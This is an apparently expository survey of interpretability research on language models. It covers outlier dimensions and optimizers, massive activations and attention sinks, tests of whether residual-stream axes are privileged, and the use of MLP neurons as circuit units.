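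A rotation changes how the total is divided between the two terms on the left, but not the similarity between tokens or the right-hand side. This suggests that the architecture and the data produce a strong signal common to many tokens, and the optimizer determines whether that signal lies on one axis or spreads over many.

#### Muon and the embeddings

Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the averaged gradient is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, Muon's step is approximately UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient by R rotates the step in the same way, to RUVᵀ. Zhang (2026) proves this symmetry for Muon and shows that AdamW lacks it. Lau and Su (2026) derive a wider family of such optimizers, including Scion, from the requirement that a change of basis shouldn't matter.

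Muon might therefore be expected to eliminate outlier dimensions, but on its own it hardly reduces them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each:

| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
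| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361.35 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, one gain per normalization layer | 66.69 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, extra embedding matrices | 703.23 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, one gain and extra matrices | 0.04 |

The extra matrices come after the embedding and before the unembedding, where they let the model mix the coordinates between the part that Adam trains and the rest of the network. They work much like the built-in rotations in Elhage and colleagues' experiments. With all three changes, Park and colleagues trained a model on one trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared.

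According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon, but the usual recipe keeps AdamW for embeddings, output matrices and scalar parameters. If these models' normalization layers also have per-coordinate gains, the models resemble the second row of the table, and we shouldn't assume that their axes are arbitrary.

Switching to Muon for fine-tuning doesn't seem to help much either. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam in fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two. This is to be expected, since pre-training has already shaped the axes before fine-tuning starts.

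#### Skip connections

In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) attribute the large coordinates partly to the skip connections that make up the residual stream. Without skip connections, each coordinate of a layer's output is a weighted sum of many earlier values. Such sums tend toward a Gaussian, and under simplifying assumptions their excess kurtosis shrinks by a factor of about d at each layer. A skip connection copies the old coordinate into the new vector, which preserves the coordinate's heavy tail.

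Their experiments partly support this. In 24-layer models with skip connections, kurtosis grew quickly with AdamW. It grew much less with KL Shampoo, an optimizer that takes whole weight matrices into account, but remained high. A model without skip connections, trained with KL Shampoo from orthogonal initial weights, had an excess kurtosis of only 0.259 in its 16th layer. This model was slightly less accurate at full precision, averaging 43.5% on eight tasks against 45.2%.

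But the SGD and OrthoAdam models of Kaul and colleagues also had skip connections, and several had a kurtosis close to 3, so skip connections aren't sufficient to produce large coordinates. They seem to preserve large coordinates that other parts of the training process create. There may also be contributing causes that are still unknown. *μnit Scaling* (2025) found outliers in the block inputs of standard models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but none in models that used a different scaling scheme, and it didn't identify the reason.

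### Massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier dimension is large for tokens throughout a text. A massive activation is far larger but appears at only a few tokens, usually the first and sometimes full stops or line breaks. It often occurs with an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

Attention sinks arise because softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In models where tokens can't attend to later ones, the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues replaced softmax with softmax-1, the share of cases in which the first token received the most attention fell from 53% to 2%. In another model, they let the first ten tokens attend to one another, and the fifth token became the sink.

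*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few coordinates of the residual stream. The skip connections carry these values through most of the network, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. The values appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62.

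The early block is an MLP. For the tokens concerned, its output on an affected coordinate is approximately λ(s·h)², where h is the normalized input, s is a trigger direction and λ is a large constant. Doubling s·h therefore quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share almost the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token reliably has the right direction because it can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector, whatever text follows. In each of the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

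The formula assumes that the SiLU nonlinearity leaves its inputs almost unchanged, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of assumption holds in only a few models. It finds that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls the effect. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this coordinate averages only about 8.8 at the affected tokens, while the resulting activations reach about 400. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer. If a single coordinate does trigger them, its size understates its importance to the computation.

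Normalization links massive activations to attention sinks. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1. The vector's root mean square is about 15.66, so RMSNorm shrinks the 1,000 to 63.9 and the others to 0.064 or −0.064. The small coordinates held almost everything that distinguished this token from other tokens, and they are now negligible. The attention heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from every token with massive activations, and they can learn to use it as a default target. Sun and colleagues compare these vectors to implicit parameters because they hardly vary with the input.

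The attention heads can work without this mechanism, though. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalization. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Also normalizing block outputs | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
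| Normalizing block outputs, but only queries and keys on input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Attention sinks remained in every version, and perplexity was no worse. Park and colleagues also found sinks in their model without outliers. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, but sinks can form without them.

### Do the large coordinates carry content?

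Kaul and colleagues noticed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and they suspect that these coordinates are artifacts of the optimizer and don't represent meaningful features. Massive activations at the first token very likely carry little information about the word there, because they appear for nearly every word in the vocabulary.

Some large coordinates have an identifiable function. In one GPT-2-sized model, coordinate 275 had the largest average value just before the output layer. A vector with only this coordinate nonzero would make the model predict roughly the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text, which is a sensible guess without any context. MLP neurons could make a prediction more or less certain, depending on which way they pushed this coordinate. Two other coordinates had a similar function, one mainly at the start of documents and the other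 in the middle of words.

In that model, chance also determined which coordinate grew. The embedding of the very common token "the" happened to start with an unusually large negative value on coordinate 275, and the first training steps amplified it. This doesn't explain why the signal stayed close to the axes, which still requires something in training that treats the axes differently from other directions.

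Coordinate 275 carries information that varies with the text, but that information is about how confident the next prediction should be. The coordinate therefore doesn't fit neatly under either "content" or "bookkeeping." It might help a probe for the model's uncertainty a lot, but it would add little to a probe for sentiment.

Attention weights suggest that certain coordinates have a consistent role across layers. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for residual-stream coordinates with unusually large attention weights. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stood out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, and coordinate 2533 in all 32 query matrices. They also set the largest individual weights in LLaMA-3-8B's key matrices to zero, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from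 66.0% to 44.2%.

That drop shows that large weights matter to a model that has learned to use them. It doesn't show that coordinates like 1512 hold knowledge, because the ablation removed 234,239 weights, not the activations of a few chosen coordinates.

A good model apparently doesn't need large coordinates at all. In the retraining experiments, OrthoAdam, built-in rotations and changes to normalization each removed them with little or no increase in perplexity. Deleting the same values from a finished model could still do great damage, because its later layers have adapted to them. That damage would be weak evidence that the values carry content, since removing a constant that every layer has adapted to can break a network even if the constant carries no information about the text.

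A coordinate's usefulness to a probe depends on how much it varies with the property being probed, not on how large it is. A probe can separate French from English perfectly using a coordinate that is 0.1 for French and −0.1 for English, but not using one that equals 20 on every token. Large coordinates can still distort similarity scores and SAE training, whether or not they carry meaning.

Small coordinates aren't necessarily arbitrary either. DynamicTanh acts on each residual-stream coordinate separately and so privileges the native axes, but the largest activation in the model that used it was only 153. Adam scales the step for every weight, not only those attached to outliers, so it could have aligned features with hundreds of coordinates of ordinary size. This would barely change kurtosis, so we have to compare what individual coordinates predict with what random directions predict.

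## Do single axes carry more meaning than random directions?

Researchers first made this comparison in image classifiers, and the early results conflicted. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the held-out images that activated a single unit most strongly, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. They used a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, an early image classifier. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. For example, one unit picked out digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole and not in its individual units.

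Bau and colleagues found the opposite in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used images in which people had marked the pixels for many concepts, such as objects, materials and colors. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was strongly active overlapped enough with the concept's marked regions. When they randomly rotated a layer's activations, fewer axes counted as detectors, even though the layer still held the same information.

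Both results can be true, because the top images can resemble one another along almost any direction if the layer maps similar images to nearby points. Suppose the images of each digit form a cluster of 1,000 points, and along some random direction the standard deviation of the ten cluster centers is three times that of the points within a cluster. The center farthest along that direction is then, on average, about 1.6 within-cluster standard deviations ahead of the next one, so the top ten images would almost all show the same digit. The direction looks like a detector for that digit only because we looked at the most extreme images.

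*Network Dissection* uses a harder test, because a direction has to match one concept from a fixed list. A random direction that mixes concepts can easily have coherent top images and still fail. Szegedy and colleagues also judged the images by eye and didn't score them, so they could have missed a moderate advantage for the units. Bau and colleagues could only detect concepts on their list.

### Comparisons without human labels

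*Soft Matching Distance*, by Khosla and Williams, compared a network's units with those of a second network instead of with human labels. The paper paired the units of two image classifiers to make the average correlation as high as possible, then gradually rotated the axes of one network. The match got steadily worse, in both early and late layers. This also happened when the networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

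Brown and colleagues found little convergence between separately trained classifiers. When they gave two networks the same first two blocks, kept those blocks fixed and trained the rest from different random starts, the neurons in the later blocks matched significantly better. This suggests that a network's axes depend partly on chance events in its early layers, whose effects carry through to the later layers.

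George Bird's test in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* needs only one network. Bird takes a plane spanned by two directions that the activation function privileges, rotates a narrow cone through a full circle in that plane, and counts the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. If the activations had no preferred directions, the share would stay roughly constant. In a trained autoencoder with 24 neurons, the share rose and fell as the cone passed the privileged directions. The swings covered around 90% of the data in some planes, but the share hardly changed in many others.

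Clustering alone doesn't show that a direction means something. Bird points out that one would have to repeat the test on subsets of the data that each correspond to a human concept. When Bird did this, some neurons responded to a single concept, though the networks were very small.

Some directions may carry more meaning than the axes, even in layers where the axes beat random directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied a layer with 256 neurons from an image classifier. They used a second network, as a stand-in for human perception, to score how similar the top five images for each neuron were. Directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than the neurons did, and this largely held for three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. Clustering has a built-in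 advantage on this score because it looks for groups of images with similar activations. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that features can lie off the axes even in a layer whose architecture privileges the axes.

### How to test the axes of a language model

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues applied the gradual-rotation test to 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba. The Mamba models are state-space models rather than transformers, and they carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. De Varda and colleagues recorded the residual stream after every block and averaged it over the tokens of each sentence.

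They compared each model's axes with three kinds of target:

- the axes of another language model, for 627 sentences;
- brain activity recorded with fMRI while people read the same sentences, where each target is one voxel, a small cube of brain tissue;
- linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word.

For each target, they calculated its correlation with every coordinate on a training set and kept the coordinate with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They then measured the correlation between the target and that coordinate on new sentences or words. The second step is essential because the best of several hundred correlations will look strong on the training set even if the coordinates are noise.

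To rotate the axes gradually, they drew a random rotation Q and applied a fraction α of it. Any rotation turns separate planes by certain angles, and Q^α multiplies each of those angles by α. Half of the 45-degree rotation in the French and sport example would be 22.5 degrees. The axes are the native ones at α = 0 and random at α = 1. If the native axes were arbitrary, the match would be equally good at every α.

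De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best match. They wrote the rotation as Q = exp(S), where Sᵀ = −S, because ordinary gradient descent on the entries of Q would soon make it non-orthogonal. With this form, Q remains a rotation however the optimizer changes the free entries of S. In two dimensions, for example, S has one free number, θ, and exp(S) is the rotation by θ. The search starts from S = 0, which gives the native axes. It may stop before it reaches the best rotation, so the highest possible score could be higher than those they report.

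### Small but consistent differences

The average correlation between models was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 for randomly rotated ones. Random rotation also lowered the average correlation with brain activity, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The table shows the differences for all targets.

| Target | Native minus random | Native axes better in |
|---|---|---|
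| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain activity, experiment 2 | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain activity, experiment 3 | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings on six senses, such as sight and touch | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
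| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The gap between models was only 8% of the native score, but it appeared in every pair. It also appeared at all four depths that de Varda and colleagues examined separately. It was about as large for two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed as for pairs from different families, although the two Pythia models matched better overall, at 0.30. For grammar, the gap tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural rules, such as those for binding pronouns.

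De Varda and colleagues also report extremely small p-values for the decline with α, below 10⁻⁶⁰ between models. We shouldn't give these much weight, because neighboring points on a smooth curve aren't independent measurements. The counts in the table are a better guide, though all 12 model pairs include the same Pythia model and so aren't fully independent either.

The brain correlations are low partly because fMRI is noisy. The table includes only the most reliable voxels, and even in those, two recordings of the same person reading the same sentences correlated on average at only 0.089 in experiment 2 and 0.131 in experiment 3.

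### What the best rotation tells us

The learned rotation did much better than the native axes for every model and every target. It reached average correlations of 0.78 for grammatical sentences, 0.68 for made-up words and about 0.6 for the other three linguistic targets. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they are better than random ones but far from the best possible.

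For linguistic features, though, the best rotation is a very demanding standard. To match a yes-or-no feature such as grammaticality, a rotation only has to align one axis with whichever direction in the space fits the feature best, which is essentially what a linear probe does. So the gap between the native axes and the best rotation mostly shows that a probe using all coordinates beats the best single coordinate, which would be true of almost any distributed code.

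De Varda and colleagues fitted a new rotation for each task, which could have made the best rotation look too good, so they also tested a single rotation for all 16 tasks. It did almost equally well, with no average score changing by more than 0.015. But the 16 tasks contain only 23 target variables, and even the smallest models have 768 dimensions, so one rotation can give each variable its own axis if the variables' directions are roughly perpendicular. The result doesn't show whether any set of axes would suit the thousands of other features that a model represents.

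Brain activity is a fairer comparison, because one rotation has to match many voxels at once. Across all language-responsive voxels, the average correlations were:

| | Random | Native | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes are about a third of the way from random to best.

### Sparser readouts and growth during training

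De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the same linguistic features. In every model, the probe weights had higher kurtosis in the native axes than after random rotations, so the weight was more concentrated on a few coordinates. They suggest that such sparse readouts could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test this.

The result is relevant to probes restricted to a few coordinates, but it doesn't show that each feature has its own coordinates. The kurtosis would also be high if the same few coordinates had large weights for every task, and de Varda and colleagues don't report how much the coordinates overlap between tasks.

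To find out when native axes start to differ from random ones, the researchers compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training. The models in each pair had the same size but different random seeds. Before training, the average gap between native and random axes was 0.003, which wasn't significantly different from zero. By the end it had grown to 0.014, with most of the growth coming after roughly 60 billion tokens. In the larger models, the overall match rose, fell and partly recovered, while the gap slowly widened, so the gap isn't simply a by-product of the models becoming more similar.

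### Could unequal variances explain the gap?

The native axes could beat random ones even if no feature lined up with any axis. This follows from what a rotation does to coordinates with very different variances, but it isn't a published finding, and De Varda and colleagues don't discuss it.

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. The large coordinate affects only one of the native axes. A random rotation spreads it over all the axes, so that it adds about 1 to the variance of each, on average. The other 99 coordinates together add about 1 more, so the large coordinate supplies about half of the variance on the rotated axes.

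If a feature lies in a random direction among the 99 ordinary coordinates, no axis is special for it, but by chance the best native axis typically has a correlation of about 0.27 with it (the match with the number for language models is a coincidence). After a random rotation, the large coordinate adds noise to every axis, and the best correlation typically falls to about 0.23. This gap is larger than the one between real models, even though the axes here have no meaning.

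De Varda and colleagues left out the first token, and also the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because the enormous values at these positions inflated the results. This removes many massive activations, but not coordinates that vary strongly throughout a text. They also standardized each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they did this before rotating, the objection fails, because no coordinate could dominate the rotated axes in this way.

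They don't state in their supplement whether they standardized before or after the rotation. Standardizing after it wouldn't change the scores, since a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either variable. This makes it more likely that they standardized first, but doesn't prove it.

Standardized coordinates can still be correlated, which may even put the native axes at a disadvantage. Suppose a shared signal supplies half of the variance of each of 100 coordinates. Every native axis then contains the same amount of this signal, which acts as noise, and the best correlation between an axis and a random feature is typically about 0.19. A rotation spreads the shared signal unevenly, so some rotated axes contain almost none of it, and the best correlation is again about 0.23. Something similar occurs in the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where de Varda and colleagues found that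 all coordinates share one direction.

So the gap between native and random axes depends on the variances and correlations of the coordinates as well as on their meaning. One could separate these effects by first whitening the activations, which means transforming them so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The whitening transformation that changes the coordinates least would keep them as close as possible to the native axes. Randomly rotating the whitened activations would then leave every variance and correlation unchanged, so any remaining gap would be much better evidence that features line up with the axes.

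The gap grows during training, but this doesn't settle the question because outlier dimensions also develop during training. For now, it seems likely but not certain that the residual-stream axes of these models carry slightly more meaning than random directions.

### Why the effect is stronger in vision

In their full study, published in 2026, Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes in brain recordings and in networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes were similar between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in that study were much closer to the best rotation than the native axes of language models are. They suggest that language models may have to reuse the same units more, because one vector has to represent grammar,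 word meaning and context.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies may have measured different kinds of coordinates. The architecture singles out the axes in a typical convolutional network, but not in a language model's residual stream. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of the 12 language models would help separate the effect of language from the effect of architecture.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi give a mathematical reason why elementwise nonlinearities could make separate networks converge on the same axes. They consider two networks that solve the same task, where each network's activations are a linear transformation of the other's at two neighboring layers. They prove that the individual axes of the earlier layer must then match too, provided the task uses them.

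The proof for ReLU relies on the bend that the function creates where its input is zero. Suppose a layer of the first network has the coordinates z₁ and z₂ before the ReLU. The next layer's responses then bend where z₁ = 0 and where z₂ = 0. If the second network's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, its responses bend where z₁ = z₂ and where z₁ = −z₂. A linear transformation can't move a bend to different inputs, so the next layers of the two networks can be linear transformations of each other only if the two networks' axes match, apart from their order and scale.

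An axis counts as used if some inputs fall on each side of its zero point and the next layer takes input from it. Let m be the smallest number of used axes a network of this design needs to solve the task, and let d be the width of the first network's layer. The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of that layer's axes have a match in the second network. If the task needs 60 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 60% of them match. Harder tasks need more neurons, so fewer axes can go unmatched at a given width. For minimal networks on hard tasks, a further theorem assumes only that the final layers are linearly equivalent, because this implies that the earlier layers are too.

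The guarantee weakens when a layer is much wider than the task requires, which may be one reason Brown and colleagues found so little convergence between image classifiers. The classifiers' layers also weren't exact linear transformations of each other, though Yamins and Nayebi have versions of their theorems for approximate equivalence.

The theory doesn't apply directly to the residual stream, which has no elementwise nonlinearity. De Varda and colleagues suggest that if a coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, perhaps because of the Adam optimizer, it could respond to the same things as those neurons. They haven't tested this yet.

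There is also some evidence that certain axes help a network perform its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for differing from them. The networks that matched were significantly more accurate, especially when the reward applied to a deep layer.

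But the measure of alignment also depends on the geometry of the whole layer. The networks that had to differ from the reference network may therefore have been forced into a worse geometry as well as different axes, while the others could learn from a network that already solved the task. A fairer test would train some networks to match the reference network's axes and others to match a rotated copy of them. Robinson (2025) puts more weight on training and concludes that the emergence of specialized neurons like those in the brain doesn't depend strictly on the architecture.

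### Special directions that aren't axes

A direction can also be special because another part of the network uses it. The output layer gives token i the score uᵢ·x, where x is the final residual-stream vector after normalization and uᵢ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Rotating the whole network turns both vectors together and leaves the score unchanged, so the direction of uᵢ has the same role whichever axes we use. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 of these directions, far more than it has axes.

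Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses the term "privileged anchor" for the direction of the token that a model is about to predict. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda removed each activation vector's component along this direction, then ranked the remaining directions by how much activations varied along them between prompts. Scrambling a few of the top-ranked directions throughout text generation changed the first token in 64% of responses and the kind of response in 42%. Scrambling 12 random dimensions changed the kind of response in only 1.5%, and the text stayed the same for about 23 tokens on average.

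These interventions may show more about high-variance directions than about the predicted token. Guda reports that the predicted token's direction is at 84 to 87 degrees to the main directions of variance, so removing it probably changes those main directions little. Scrambling the ordinary principal components might have had much the same effect as these interventions. The angle isn't very surprising, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

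Another of Guda's comparisons better supports using the predicted token as a reference. Guda measured how tightly folded the activations were in each group of directions and found that the folding decreased from the top-ranked group to the rest. Ranking directions by variance alone, without removing the predicted token's direction, reproduced about 80% of this decrease for the simplest prompts but only 46% for the most varied ones.

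*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses "privileged" in yet another sense, for internal representations that a model can report on and use flexibly in its reasoning. Neither this claim nor Guda's implies that the native axes are special. A direction of either kind could lie anywhere in the space, so a probe would usually need to combine many coordinates to read it.

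## Are MLP neurons good units for explaining a computation?

MLP neurons are more likely than residual-stream coordinates to be individually meaningful, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Yet for several years most interpretability researchers considered them poor units, because many neurons fire on unrelated inputs and early attempts to describe them mostly failed. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that year could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata recounts both results in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Much of the field concluded that it had to train a second model, such as an SAE, to find better units.

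Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce questioned this conclusion. They pointed out that earlier work had compared SAE latents with the coordinates of an MLP's output, which have no special role in the architecture, so it had not fairly tested the neurons themselves.

### How to test a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that reproduces the network's behavior on one task. Its nodes are units such as neurons or SAE latents, and its edges are the influences between them. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

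Their main task is subject-verb agreement. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to score "have" above "has". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose the circuit and 40 to test it. The metric m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

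To test a circuit, they replace every unit outside it with that unit's average over the dataset. This removes what the unit carries about the particular sentence. They then compute

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀),

where m₀ is the metric when all units have their average values. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units averaged and all the others intact. Despite the name, a low completeness score is better, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

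Suppose m is 5 for the full model and m₀ is 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If replacing the circuit's units with their averages brings m down to 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. The second test matters because even when a circuit can do the task alone, the other units may also be able to do it without the circuit, in which case both scores would be high.

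### Why neurons give smaller circuits than MLP outputs

Arora and colleagues tested four kinds of coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B: MLP neurons, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. They also tested SAE latents for the last three. For each kind of unit, they estimated how much every unit contributed to m and kept those with the highest estimates.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. This is surprising at first, because an MLP's output is only a matrix times its neurons' activations, so both descriptions contain the same contribution to the residual stream. Let Δhⱼ be the change in neuron j between the two sentences of a pair, wⱼ the vector through which the neuron writes to the stream, and Δy the resulting change in the MLP's output. If g is the gradient of m with respect to that output, then

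Σⱼ Δhⱼ(wⱼ·g) = Σᵢ Δyᵢgᵢ.

The left-hand side sums the neurons' estimated contributions, and the right-hand side sums those of the output coordinates. The totals are equal, but they can be divided very differently. If only one neuron contributes, the left-hand side has one nonzero term, while the right-hand side may have nonzero terms for all 4,096 coordinates.

In an appendix, Arora and colleagues show that the contributions of neurons vary more and include more extreme values than those of output coordinates, so a few neurons account for more of the total than a few output coordinates do. The most important neurons come from layers throughout the model, while the most important output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

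The researchers suggest that neurons do better because the elementwise nonlinearity privileges their axes. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the number of units as well as the axes. Each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates, so neurons allow a finer selection. Comparing the neurons with randomly rotated axes of the same hidden layer would be a cleaner test.

#### The attribution method

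Circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents when the researchers estimated contributions with Integrated Gradients, the usual method. This method moves one unit in small steps from its value for the partner sentence to its value for the original sentence, averages the gradient of m over these steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the unit. Ten steps require ten backward passes through the network, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

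RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time, needs only one backward pass. It freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the given sentence: RMSNorm's divisor, the attention weights, and the factor σ(x) in SiLU(x) = x·σ(x). The network is then linear, except where a SwiGLU layer multiplies its two branches. Multiplying each branch by its gradient and adding the results gives twice the product there. For example, branches of 3 and 4 have a product of 12, but the sum is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. RelP therefore halves the gradient at that point. The freezing affects only the estimates, and the tests of faithfulness and completeness use the original model.

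With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE latents. So part of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from how researchers had measured contributions. Neurons were also competitive with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In Llama, neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers chose the circuit without using the partner sentences.

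The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach faithfulness above 80%. A person could read through a list of 200 neurons, but not a diagram with 100,000 edges.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the second main case, the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries somewhat like SAEs, to study this task in a different model. Arora and colleagues repeated the study using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

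For the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons with large contributions. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found. Multiplying the activations in a group by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most top answers from the capital to the state.

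The interventions are good evidence that some neurons have a specific and understandable effect. They are weaker evidence of how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 for having meaningful descriptions. The other 234 also contributed to the answer, so a full explanation would have to include them.

Neurons in a small circuit can have more than one meaning. One neuron in the agreement circuit has an automatically generated description that mentions the term "Times". The neuron with the largest contribution at the last noun responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. This second role can't interfere in the test sentences, because they follow simple English templates and contain no Russian. The circuit's faithfulness would be just as high if every neuron in it had ten other roles that the templates never trigger.

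The experiments therefore support using neurons to locate a computation more strongly than they support reading a meaning from each neuron. Polysemantic neurons may be good enough for locating a computation.

### Separating the meanings of one neuron

Some neurons look more confusing than they are because researchers describe what activates them and ignore what they add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active in two unrelated texts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of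 the time or less. A neuron could still have different functions in different texts.

If a neuron does mix several meanings, its weights may reveal them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that needs no input text. It starts with one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary. If the neuron stands for a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near the average, which gives the scores a high kurtosis. Neither the scores nor their kurtosis depends on the axes of the residual stream.

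To check the idea, they used neurons that earlier researchers had identified as representing a single concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo 7B.

ROTATE looks for a vector v that has a higher kurtosis than w but still points in a similar direction. It minimizes

−λ log(1 + Kurt(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w),

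where Kurt(v) is the kurtosis of v's token scores and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The method gets v by reflecting w, which keeps its length the same. A reflection can turn w into any vector of that length, so only the cosine term ties v to the neuron. After finding one such "channel", ROTATE hides the tokens that contributed most to it and searches again, 50 times in all.

The researchers then asked a language model to describe each channel and to write some texts that fit the description and some that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. For comparison, they used the same method to describe the SAE latents closest to each neuron's weights.

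| Share of channels that passed | ROTATE | SAE latents | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
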